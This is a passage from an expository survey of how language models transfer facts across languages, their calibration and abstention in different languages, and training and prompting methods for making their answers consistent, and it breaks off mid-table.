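No model reached 50% overall on CLKT_X in any language. Scores were still much higher than on CLiKA, even in French, where Llama 8B scored 46.8% on CLKT_X and 7.0% on CLiKA. Poor translation can't be the only reason for the difference, since Llama 8B could translate most of CLiKA's names into French. It may be able to translate a name when asked, but not as an unwritten step in answering another question.

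Years don't need translating either, yet the models got them right less often than cities. One reason may be that there are only 20 cities to choose from and well over 100 possible years. The published margins of error, about one point either way, are probably too small, because the 6,000 test questions cover only 600 facts, each worded ten ways.

Further pretraining in the target language had mixed effects. A version of Llama 8B with extra Polish pretraining scored 42.4% in Polish, compared with 27.9% for the ordinary version. Extra Japanese pretraining raised the Japanese score from 14.9% to 18.8%, and extra Chinese pretraining made almost no difference to the Chinese score. The Japanese gain came entirely from cities, and accuracy on years fell from 8.8% to 5.0%. Only the Polish version improved on both cities and years, but it is based on a slightly newer Llama, which may account for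 part of the gain.

Alignment training had a larger effect on all but the smallest model. It rewards a model for representing a sentence and its translation similarly, and trains it to follow instructions across languages. After alignment training, Llama 3B improved from 18.3% to 31.4% in Chinese and from 27.5% to 47.7% in Polish, the highest score in the study. Bielik, a Polish model that learned the facts in Polish, improved from 15.4% to 37.5% in Czech. The smallest model, Llama 1B, got worse in both Chinese and Polish.

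### Real facts missing from the Persian text

The Persian experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* comes closer to the way models ordinarily learn, because it tested real facts from English pretraining. With every mention of their subjects removed from the Persian text, the model scored 39.9% in Persian on the facts it got right in English. Some of these answers must have been guesses, because it also scored 24.4% on facts it got wrong in English. That is close to the floor of 26.0%, the original model's score on all the Persian questions before it had any Persian training. If 24.4% is the success rate of guessing, the share of facts that transferred is

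(39.9 − 24.4) ÷ (100 − 24.4) = 0.21

or about a fifth. The true share could be somewhat higher, since some of the correct English answers were also guesses.

The result depends on how much text the researchers removed. When they deleted only sentences containing both the subject and the answer, the score was 48.9%, probably because the model could still learn the fact from neighbouring sentences. Deleting every mention of the subject prevents this, but then the model never sees the name in Persian. In ordinary training, a model may see a name in a language without seeing the fact, which could make transfer easier than in this experiment. The researchers tried to allow for this by putting the names back in neutral sentences, but the score fell to 35.6%. Repeated training on the same few sentence patterns may have harmed the model.

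The score was 41.5% for internationally known subjects and 25.0% for subjects from Persian culture, which English text rarely mentions, so there is no sign that facts about the Persian subjects transferred. The overall score rose to 49.9% when the researchers picked the wrong answers at random. A model can often eliminate random answers without knowing the fact, for example by linking a Persian name with Iranian cities.

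### From other languages into English

Most of these experiments start from English. *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual* (Kang and Kim, 2025) tests the opposite direction, using questions about Chinese, Korean and Arabic culture. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite correctly answered 78% of the questions about Korean culture in Korean, but 68% in English translation.

They then continued pretraining the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 100,000 Korean statements about Korean culture. In one version, each statement began with "Let's think in Korean".

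| Further training | Korean questions (%) | Same questions in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 62.8 |
| Korean statements | 65.3 | 62.9 |
| Korean statements with the prefix | 66.0 | 64.5 |
| Statements translated into English | 64.3 | 64.6 |

Kang and Kim conclude that the Korean statements alone didn't transfer to English, but the Korean score didn't rise either. The statements weren't directly related to the test questions, so the model may have learned nothing the test covered. The English gains are under two points on 1,345 questions, which could be due to chance. The Chinese edits by Hu and colleagues are better evidence about transfer into English, because they clearly worked in Chinese but left the English answers almost unchanged.

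### Why the methods give different amounts

The raw scores can't be compared directly because guessing inflates them by different amounts. Llama favoured the edited answer 54% of the time in Urdu and correctly answered 47% of the questions about invented people in French. A different, much smaller model got 39.9% of the facts it was taught in English right when tested in Persian. After allowing for guesses, little or nothing transferred to Urdu, almost half transferred to French, and about a fifth transferred to Persian.

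An edit may also fail because the model learned a different answer earlier. If BLOOM had separately learned from Greek text that Steve Jobs worked for Apple, that memory could survive an edit aimed at an English sentence. Facts about invented people avoid this problem because the model has no earlier answers about them. Editing is the weakest guide to ordinary pretraining, both because older answers can persist and because an edit changes one or a few layers to fit a particular wording, whereas pretraining adjusts the whole model over many texts.

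Fine-tuning on CLKT_X makes transfer unusually easy. The names are spelled the same in every language, and half of the people are taught in both languages, which gives the model practice at matching English questions with foreign ones. When Gaber and colleagues added invented facts to pretraining from scratch, without either advantage, almost nothing transferred between English and Arabic. Fine-tuning also starts from a finished model, which has already learned a good deal about how its languages correspond. The CLKT_X results show that a new fact can cross between languages under favourable conditions, but they probably overstate how often this would happen for a rare name written in another script.

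The Persian study is the best guide to facts learned in ordinary pretraining. It suggests that a model can sometimes recall a widely documented fact learned in English in a language with a different script, but rarely an obscure one. However, its model has only 572 million parameters and learned English before Persian. Large models usually learn their languages together, so the share of facts that transfers could be quite different.

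## Whether models know in which languages they are unreliable

A model that fails to recall a fact in another language could still signal doubt. Comparing confidence with accuracy in each language is one way to test the view that only the model's certainty differs between languages. If Gemini 2.5 Flash is merely less certain of Kreeda Bharti's founding year in Hebrew than in Hindi, its confidence should be lower in Hebrew too. If a model holds a different answer in the other language, as LLaMA2 may have done with Toronto, it can be confident and wrong.

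### Expected calibration error

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. To measure it, researchers usually sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|)

Suppose a model is 90% confident in every English answer and right 88% of the time, but 85% confident in every Thai answer and right 55% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 2 points in English and 30 in Thai. Its accuracy is 33 points lower in Thai but its confidence is only 5 points lower, so a Thai user gets almost no warning that the answers are less reliable. If the model were 55% confident in every Thai answer, its ECE in Thai would be zero, but its answers would be no more accurate.

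ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so most studies also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The hypothetical model would score 50%, no better than chance, because all its answers in a language have the same confidence.

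### Where the confidence figure comes from

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from how often repeated answers agree, or from a confidence level stated in its output, such as "80% sure".

Token probabilities are hard to compare across languages because the same name may be one token in one language and three in another. Multiplying the probabilities penalizes longer answers, so *MlingConf* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the geometric mean instead, but this can inflate the scores of longer answers. Suppose a model gives a one-token name a probability of 0.60. In another language the name has three tokens, and the model gives the first 0.60 and the other two 0.99 each, because the first nearly determines the rest. The geometric mean is 0.60 in the first language and 0.84 in the second, although the model's confidence in the fact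 is no higher.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this, since the answer is a single letter. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 open models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, and the percentages the models stated were the worst. Without the answer options, token probabilities were less well calibrated than confidence expressed in words (an expected calibration error of 0.54 against 0.49). The researchers attribute this to the probabilities measuring how fluent the text is.

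Phrases that express doubt pose a problem too, because readers interpret them differently. When Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of several languages how confident various phrases sounded, Japanese speakers rated the most confident phrases lower than speakers of the other languages did.

### Calibration by language

Xue and colleagues put 1,238 trivia questions to GPT-3.5 in five languages and asked it to state its confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 16.5% in English, 24.3% in Chinese, 26.5% in French, 34.5% in Japanese and 38.2% in Thai. But its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, was 80% in English and 87% in Thai. GPT-3.5 could therefore rank its Thai answers by reliability at least as well as its English ones, and its larger calibration error in Thai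 came from its overall level of confidence.

The largest comparison comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*. They tested eight families of models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on a multiple-choice exam in 15 languages. Five of the eight illustrate the range:

| | ECE, English (%) | ECE, other languages (%) | AUROC, English (%) | AUROC, other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
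| Llama 3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 80.4 | 64.1 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 74.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 64.7 | 56.4 |

Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, where its confidence fell further than its accuracy. This fits the idea that models are less certain in other languages. Aya was overconfident in every language, with an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 49%. This would be expected of a model that is confidently wrong, but Aya was nearly as badly calibrated in English, so language can't be the main cause.

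Llama 3's poor results may be partly due to the test format. In Chinese it answered 23.1% of the questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but leaving Chinese out lowers its average ECE only to about 22%. Guessing may explain why AUROC was lower in other languages than in English on this test but not on the trivia test. A lucky guess on a multiple-choice question counts as a correct answer with low confidence, and lucky guesses are more common in weaker languages.

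The calibration gap between languages remained when questions had no answer options. Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 3 on open questions drawn from English web searches and found that its expected calibration error (ECE), averaged across four ways of measuring confidence, was 17.6% in English and 35.4% in the other languages.

*Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026), which used questions from the same collection, provides the clearest case of confidence failing to fall with accuracy. Qwen3 8B answered 18% of the questions correctly in Spanish and 12% in Japanese. The ECE of its stated confidence was 59% in Spanish and 72% in Japanese. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its stated confidence averaged about 77% in Spanish and 84% in Japanese.

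Larger models do better, but their phrasing shows the same tendency. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin.

### Signs of error inside the model

A model's internal representations may contain signs of uncertainty that don't show in its answers. Zhou and colleagues measured how probable each final answer was at earlier layers. In most languages other than English, the best-calibrated layers came shortly before the last one. For each language, they averaged the probabilities from the layers that were better calibrated than the last layer on a set of practice questions. This cut Llama 3's average expected calibration error on the exam from 22.4% to 6.0%, and Aya's from 24.4% to 11.4%.

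These gains come partly from selecting the best layer. Models usually become more certain from layer to layer, so at some layer the average confidence is likely to be close to the average accuracy by chance. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It rose from 64% to 73% for Llama 3 but stayed at 68% for Aya. Llama 3's earlier layers therefore seem to contain better information about which answers are right, while Aya's mostly provide a more suitable level of confidence. On the open questions the method helped much less, and it made calibration in English worse.

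Kyriakou and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal representations whether its answer is right. They trained it only on French questions and applied it to other languages. For Qwen3 8B, the AUROC was 82% in French, 82% in Spanish, 80% in Russian and 64% in Japanese. A probe trained on Japanese reached 87% in Japanese, so the model's representations did contain the information, but the French probe missed much of it. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 67%.

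The success in Spanish and Russian suggests that languages share some internal sign of a doubtful answer, but they may not share the facts themselves. The probe may respond to something as general as an unfamiliar name, which would make errors more likely in any language. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), another method that looks for errors in internal representations, also scored lower in languages that are rarer in training, with 98% in English and 89% in Bengali.

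### Whether abstention carries over from English

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, tested methods developed in English for getting a model to abstain, or decline to answer, when it does not know. They counted a decision as correct if the model abstained when its answer would have been wrong, or answered when it would have been right. One method asked the model for a confidence score. With this method, Aya-13B made correct decisions 61% of the time in high-resource languages and 49% in seven low-resource ones, all from South Asia. In the low-resource languages it gave the same score, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

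Results were better when the model criticized its proposed answer in three languages related to that of the question, and then decided whether the answer was true. GPT-4 decided correctly 67.8% of the time in the low-resource languages, compared with 61.7% when the criticism was in English. These scores need a baseline, because a model that is wrong on 60% of questions would score 60% by never answering.

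Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, studied questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" A probe trained on Qwen2.5-7B's representations of English questions told true premises from false ones with 89% accuracy in English and 79% in Khmer. Adjusting for the overall difference between two languages' representations closed most of such accuracy gaps.

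The model used this information much less in its answers. It handled 31% of the false-premise questions correctly in English, 20% in Vietnamese and 8% in Khmer. A hint that the premise might be false raised the Vietnamese figure to 44% but the Khmer figure only to 12%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models underuse the information they represent. However, they gave the hint only with questions whose premise was false, so it may have made the model more likely to reject any premise, including true ones.

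*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) found this kind of drawback to greater caution when it tested models on mathematics problems, some of them unsolvable. When warned that a problem might have no solution, the most multilingual models caught the unsolvable ones about equally often in English, French and Greek, but they wrongly rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English.

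Fine-tuning a model in some languages can also make it overconfident in others. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made models more confident, but not more accurate, in low-resource languages that the fine-tuning data did not include.

### Guesses and refusals

In low-resource languages, most models seem to guess more often than they refuse. *SWORD* (2026) asked models to judge whether statements based on Wikidata were true or false in eight languages. The instructions asked for a definite answer, and two of the models answered "Unsure" less than once per 500 statements, so their differences between languages came almost entirely from wrong judgements. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) explicitly allowed models to refuse, but they typically attempted more than 94% of tasks, including in languages they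 handled badly. Those tasks were writing, translation and coding, which models may be more likely to attempt than factual questions.

One exception is Qwen2-72B, which *TiEBe* (2025), a test on notable events around the world, found often declined to answer questions that weren't in English. A low score in another language can therefore reflect caution as well as error, and a benchmark that counts refusals as mistakes doesn't separate the two.

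One might expect models to invent more in languages they know less well. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, looked for hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, in long answers from 11 models in 30 languages. They trained another model to flag the hallucinated tokens and corrected its count for its own errors:

hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) ÷ (recall × all tokens)

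Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. If the detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, the estimated hallucination rate is 16%.

The models' average rates were between 7% and 12%, and a language's rate did not correlate with its resource level. Sindhi had the lowest rate, 5.8%, and Hebrew the highest, 16.8%. But the questions came from each language's own Wikipedia, so the Sindhi and Hebrew figures concern different facts. The researchers also had human annotations for only five languages, all high-resource. For the rest, they estimated the detector's precision and recall using errors that GPT-4 had inserted. The result is weak evidence that models are equally reliable on the same fact in every language.

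Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found higher hallucination rates in lower-resource European languages. Up to 60% of the answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, contained a hallucination, with the highest rate in Icelandic. The models were given the relevant text, so the errors reflect poor reading or writing of Icelandic more than missing facts.

### Disagreement as a warning

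When a model gives conflicting answers in two languages, at least one is wrong. *MKA* (2025) uses this to decide when a model should abstain, by asking it the question in several related languages and looking for a consensus. Feng and colleagues likewise found that their method made the best decisions when criticisms in different languages conflicted.

Checking whether a model gives the same answer in two languages is more useful for some languages than for others. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English and Tamil. It is right in both languages on 50, only in English on 20, and only in Tamil on 5. It is wrong in both on the other 25, and on 10 of those it gives the same wrong answer. The answers therefore agree on 60 questions, and 50 of those answers, or 83%, are right. Across all 100 questions, the model is right 70% of the time in English and 55% in Tamil. Ignoring the answers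 that disagree loses a Tamil speaker 5 right answers and an English speaker 20.

If the model makes the same mistake in both languages on all 25 questions, its answers agree on 75 questions, but only 67% of those answers are right. An English speaker who trusts only the answers that match the Tamil ones will therefore be wrong more often than one who trusts every English answer.

Shared mistakes are common in at least one kind of task. *FirmCORe* (2026) tests whether models can work out how two companies might collaborate. Gemma 3 12B gave the same wrong answer in both languages for 38.8% of question pairs and different wrong answers for another 43.3%, so checking for disagreement would have missed nearly half of the cases in which both answers were wrong. The newer Qwen3.6-27B gave the same wrong answer for 21.5% of pairs. It also labelled 90% of its Chinese answers as high-confidence, and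 32% of those were wrong.

These are reasoning tasks, and the rate for factual recall could be quite different. But BLOOM gave the same wrong answer in English, Spanish and Vietnamese when recalling a fact, and a popular misconception that appears in texts in many languages could also lead a model to make the same mistake in each. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore measures consistency as the share of correct English judgements that are also correct in the other language, so shared mistakes do not raise the score.

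## Whether training can make answers agree

Developers can train a model to give the same answer in every language, although that answer may be wrong. The results of this training can also help explain why answers differ between languages. If training on some facts improves answers about others, the model had probably already stored those other facts and became better at retrieving them. If only answers about the trained facts improve, the training just taught the model those facts.

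### Mixed and parallel text

One approach is to continue pretraining on text that mixes languages (code-switched text) or puts a passage next to its translation (parallel text). Another approach, word alignment, adds a training objective that rewards the model for matching words with their translations.

Ai and colleagues compared models trained with code-switching, word alignment or instruction tuning with similar models that lacked that training. Their test puts a foreign name in an English sentence. Code-switching and word alignment both made XLM-R clearly more consistent, especially for languages with non-Latin scripts. But the test sentences also mix languages, which may favour the model trained on code-switched text. Instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as requests, helped mT5 slightly and did not help Llama 3.1 8B. When Gaber and colleagues pretrained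 models from scratch, no amount of code-switching let the models transfer invented facts between English and Arabic.

Studies of small models disagree about whether training on code-switched text makes a model's representations of different languages more similar. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, trained models on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. Code-switching made the models' representations of matching passages more similar, especially between languages with different scripts, and the effect persisted after later training on single-language documents. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) found that code-switching helped a model match English sentences with their Dutch translations but made matching with Chinese worse.

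Parallel text has a clearer effect, but mainly on translation. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing bilingual documents, about 2% of the training data, badly hurt translation but left performance on other cross-lingual tasks largely unchanged.

### Right answers and majority answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a given answer to each question, so someone has to supply the right answers. In *CALM*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) took the preferred answers from the model itself. They asked it each question several times in several languages and chose the most common answer. For each language in which the model had answered differently, they translated a response containing the preferred answer and paired it with the model's differing response, which they treated as rejected. They then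 trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

On commonsense questions, CALM raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 52.1% to 57.6% in Chinese and from 73.1% to 74.1% in English. Its measure of consistency rose from 57.7% to 61.1%. Accuracy also improved in languages left out of training.

The majority answer was only slightly more accurate than answers in a single language, so the training data contained many errors. Removing them didn't help. The model scored 62.5% on English medical exam questions after DPO on only the correct majority answers, and 63.5% after training on all majority answers. Wang, Fan and colleagues suggest that the wrong responses still showed a better grasp of the question. The filtered dataset was also smaller, which could have hidden a benefit from filtering.

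CALM did less well in a comparison by the developers of a rival method. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied CALM to five models on a general-knowledge exam in 12 languages. All five became more consistent, but Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 2.2 points in English and 5.0 points in the other languages. The researchers blame votes from low-resource languages in which models do little better than chance. That explanation is doubtful, because they had already excluded Swahili and Yoruba for near-chance performance.

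### Multiplying the probabilities

Their own method, direct consistency optimization (DCO), combines probabilities instead of counting votes. It starts from an objective with two parts, which training should make as small as possible:

loss = KL(trained model, original model) − β × average log(probability of the translated answer in the other language)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones. The second part rewards answers to which the original model gives a high probability in the other language, and β sets the strength of that reward. If translation is perfect, the best solution is

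new probability ∝ original probability in this language × (original probability in the other language)^β

DCO trains the model directly towards this target. It needs matching questions and candidate answers in both languages, but not the right answers.

Suppose a model gives Ottawa a probability of 0.8 and Toronto 0.2 in English, but 0.4 and 0.6 in Chinese. With β = 1, multiplying each city's English and Chinese probabilities gives 0.32 for Ottawa and 0.12 for Toronto. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.73 and 0.27 in both languages, so the Chinese answer changes from Toronto to Ottawa.

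This works if a model is more certain when it is right. Liu, Qi and colleagues checked this for Qwen2.5-14B on the exam, using entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1.39 when all four are equally likely. Entropy averaged 0.41 for questions the model got right and 0.98 for those it got wrong. An exact combination of the languages would score 77.0%, compared with 72.5% for English alone. For general knowledge, at least, these results fit the view that weaker languages often differ in certainty.

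The largest gains were on BMLAMA, in experiments that paired English with one other language at a time. On facts outside the training set, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy rose from 35.8% to 53.4% in the other languages and from 61.2% to 68.4% in English.

### The PolyFact comparison

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared DCO with three other methods on the same data. They started with about 100,000 facts from Wikidata and had an AI model write each one as a question with four options in 12 languages. They then removed about 41%, including whole categories such as genre and place of birth, which produced too many ambiguous questions. In an early version, always choosing the option that was most often a correct answer elsewhere would have scored 70%. New wrong options reduced that to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The final dataset has 58,807 facts, 2,039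 of them for testing.

One of the methods was a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO a model answers the same question several times, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Here the model answered each fact eight times in all 12 languages. Each set of 12 answers received

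reward = sum of the scores in the 12 languages + 1 if all 12 answers are right

A right answer scores 1, a wrong option scores 0, and any answer that isn't one of the options scores −0.5. Nine right answers and three wrong options earn 9, while twelve right answers earn 13.

GRPO would normally compare answers within one language. The researchers pooled all the languages' answers to a fact into one group, so a fact that the model always gets right in every language, or always gets wrong in every language, has no effect on training. They say this directs training towards facts that the model answers differently in different languages. Their description does not make clear whether the comparison is between the eight totals. If so, a fact that is always right in Spanish and always wrong in Japanese would also have no effect, because the totals would be equal.

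They also tested CM-Align, which uses the model's behaviour in English as the standard for other languages. The two starting models were OLMo 2, trained mainly on English, and the multilingual Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. Accuracy in the table is the average for nine higher-resource languages. The free answers are to KLAR questions, which have no options, in seven languages used in training and ten that were not:

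| | PolyFact accuracy | PolyFact RankC | Free answers, trained languages | Free answers, unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 at the start (%) | 46.7 | 57.3 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| SFT (change in points) | +4.1 | −0.6 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +5.9 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +1.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| GRPO | +2.7 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 at the start (%) | 54.2 | 62.4 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
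| SFT (change in points) | +6.9 | +3.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +5.9 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.1 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| GRPO | +5.2 | +1.6 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

SFT gave the best accuracy on PolyFact, and DCO gave the best consistency. For free-form answers, CM-Align helped OLMo most and GRPO helped Qwen most, in both trained and unseen languages. English is a useful standard for OLMo because the model is much better in English than in any other language. DCO barely changed Qwen's free-form answers, probably because it mainly reorders candidate answers, and free-form questions don't provide any.

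GRPO didn't make OLMo more consistent on PolyFact, although it was meant to. Among unseen languages, free-answer accuracy rose from 14.1% to 26.7% in Catalan and from 24.4% to 35.9% in Dutch, but fell slightly in Greek and Hebrew.

### Parallel text before fine-tuning

The researchers also tried continuing pretraining on 235 million tokens of parallel text, mostly translated talks, before applying the other methods. OLMo's RankC on PolyFact rose by 1.3 points and its accuracy hardly changed. Qwen's accuracy fell by 5.2 points in the higher-resource languages and 2.7 in the others. Free-form answers got worse in both models, by 5 to 12 points.

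Their explanation is that OLMo had seen little text connecting its languages, whereas Qwen's languages were already aligned, so the unusual text only disrupted them. They didn't test this. Qwen's results also varied by language, improving from 68.6% to 70.4% in English but falling from 60.9% to 51.4% in French. The drop on free-answer questions looks more like a problem with producing answers than lost knowledge, since OLMo lost 12 points on these questions in English but only 1.6 on PolyFact's English multiple-choice questions.

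### What changed inside OLMo

Readings of OLMo's layers show a pattern similar to the misreading of Ottawa as Toronto. For one Spanish question, "London" ranked highly in the original model's later layers, but the Spanish "Londres" did not. After GRPO, "Londres" ranked above "London". A Chinese example showed the same change.

The broader measurements are harder to interpret. The researchers looked for neurons (individual units within a layer) that were active mainly in one language. GRPO raised the number assigned to English from 1,671 to 2,310 and lowered the number for Bengali from 424 to 271. The researchers associate GRPO with less specialization by language, but these counts can't show that because they always select the most specialized 1% of neurons, so the total stays the same however specialized the model is.

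The researchers also compared the attention heads that matter most for each language. SFT increased the overlap between languages more than GRPO did, from 25% to 90% for German and French, yet it improved free answers much less. Sharing more heads therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make facts available in another language. The researchers acknowledge that these measurements are correlations.

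### Reaching stored facts or learning new ones

The gains on facts outside the training data are some evidence that the models had already stored the answers. The KLAR results exclude facts that overlap with PolyFact, so GRPO can't have directly taught the model the answers tested there. DCO's gains on BMLAMA are stronger evidence in one respect, because the model was never told during training which answers were right. Liu, Qi and colleagues also used DCO to train Qwen2.5-14B only on 390 questions about high school microeconomics. Its accuracy in languages other than English rose by 3.8 points in anatomy and 12.4 points in college mathematics.

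But a model can also improve by learning how to answer. The most common fault in OLMo's original free answers was incoherence, such as random numbers or the word "what", and von Rad, Arts and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's gain to fixing it. Accuracy in English rose by 10.9 points, more than the average for the trained languages, which suggests that much of the improvement did not come from transferring knowledge between languages.

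DCO's gains also depended on training and testing with similar questions. Training on BMLAMA itself raised both accuracy and RankC on BMLAMA by 12 points or more outside English. Training on PolyFact instead raised accuracy on BMLAMA by only about 2 points and RankC by 0.5 or less. The models and sets of languages differed, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that much of the larger gain came from learning BMLAMA's types of question.

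Even a real gain on facts left out of training wouldn't show that languages share one store of knowledge, because training could also make weak, separate memories of well-documented facts easier to use. Alignment training usually helped invented facts transfer between languages in the study by Lasik and colleagues, but fine-tuning on ambiguous names barely helped with real local ones.

### When the wrong answer spreads

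DCO's formula can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose that in Hindi a model gives a probability of 0.7 to 1992, the correct year for Kreeda Bharti, and 0.3 to 1990, but in English it gives 0.1 to 1992 and 0.9 to 1990. The products are 0.07 for 1992 and 0.27 for 1990, so after training the model would answer 1990 in both languages, with a probability of 0.79. The method preserves a correct answer in the smaller language only if the model is uncertain about its wrong answer in the larger one.

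Errors can spread from a smaller language too. When Liu, Qi and colleagues paired English with Yoruba, RankC rose from 45.7 to 57.2, but accuracy fell by 15.9 points in English and 1.2 in Yoruba. When they set β to 0.1 for English and 10 for Yoruba, accuracy instead rose by 3.0 points in English and 1.4 in Yoruba, and RankC rose from 45.7 to 51.7. These settings make the Yoruba target the tenth power of the English one, so both still rank the answers in the same order, but English has far more influence on that order.

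These weights make training more likely to overwrite a fact that the model knows only in the smaller language. With the same weights for English and Swahili, 54% of the Swahili answers changed, for a net gain of 4.2 points. Many changes were probably from one wrong guess to another, but some may have replaced right answers with wrong ones, which the net figure would not show.

von Rad, Arts and colleagues counted the facts on which all 12 languages gave the same answer. With DCO, the share on which OLMo was right in every language rose from 1.7% to 6.4%, and the share on which it gave the same wrong answer rose from 1.5% to 4.1%. More than a third of the new agreement was therefore on errors. For Qwen it was about a sixth. GRPO didn't increase shared errors on PolyFact, but on a general-knowledge exam it raised OLMo's full agreement by 0.2 points on right answers and 1.5 on wrong ones. The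 exam has only about 400 questions per language, so this amounts to roughly six questions and could be chance.

A reward based only on agreement carries the same risk. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) used GRPO to train models on maths problems, rewarding answers that were common across languages. Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy rose from 44.2% to 59.3%, but its accuracy in Swahili fell from 19.8% to 17.6%. Agreement is probably a better sign of correctness in maths than in factual recall, because mistakes in maths tend to produce different numbers.

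Alignment can also remove differences that ought to remain. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B with three alignment methods and tested it in six languages. One method raised accuracy on a general-knowledge exam by 1.9 points but lowered it by 3.4 on questions about local customs and everyday life. All three methods made the model choose the answer that was right for the United States or Britain more often. The researchers had removed the country from these questions, so the language was the only clue to the expected answer. Language is an imperfect clue to where a user lives, but a model that gave the American emergency number to everyone who asked in Korean would mislead most of them.

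## Whether prompting or steering recovers the missing answer

A model may fail a question in Japanese but answer it correctly when told to reason in Spanish. Its weights are the same in both attempts, so they apparently already contained the fact. Further training is less direct evidence, because it can add facts as well as make existing ones easier to retrieve. Researchers have tried to recover answers by changing the prompt and by altering the model's internal representations while it runs. But a new prompt can contain a clue, and extra attempts give the model more chances to guess correctly.

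### Going through English

The simplest method is to have the model translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. Diskind and colleagues put all three steps in one prompt, written in the language of the question. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.6% on ECLeKTic's local facts, and from 54.6% to 66.2% on CLIKE, a set of Wikidata facts that Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested. Among the larger languages, Chinese and Japanese gained most, and Japanese rose from 39.3% to 67.2% on CLIKE.

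Each step can fail, though. If a model translates 90% of questions correctly, knows 80% of the answers in English and translates 90% of those back correctly, it will be right about 65% of the time. If each translation works only 80% of the time, the figure drops to 51%, and asking directly may be better. Lu and colleagues ran the three steps as separate prompts and got poor results on factual questions, even though they counted an answer as right if it appeared anywhere in the first five tokens. They attribute the poor results to translation errors accumulating.

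*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes a word problem in which a man sends two letters to each of several people. The model's English version of the problem had him sending two letters in total, so its answer was wrong. It answered correctly when it reasoned in the original language. In a factual question, a name is the detail most likely to be mistranslated.

English can also be a poor language for retrieving a local fact. In one example from Diskind and colleagues, an Italian question asks where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz got his law degree. Through English, the model gave the obvious guess, the University of Buenos Aires, but through Spanish it gave the correct answer, the National University of La Plata.

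A compromise is to translate only parts of the prompt. *Beyond English* (2025) tested 24 combinations of translated and untranslated parts and reports that the best combination for a given language beat both translating the whole prompt and translating none of it. Picking the best of so many results will produce some advantage by luck alone.

### Letting the model choose the language

Diskind and colleagues (June 2026) call their broader approach cross-lingual exploration. In one version, the model first considers where the fact comes from, then picks a language to answer in. In others, it makes about a dozen separate attempts and the researchers combine the answers. They took a majority vote for CLIKE, but for ECLeKTic they mostly used a selection step that can favour an answer produced by only a few attempts, since the model may give a local fact in just one or two languages.

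| Method | ECLeKTic (%) | CLIKE (%) |
|---|---|---|
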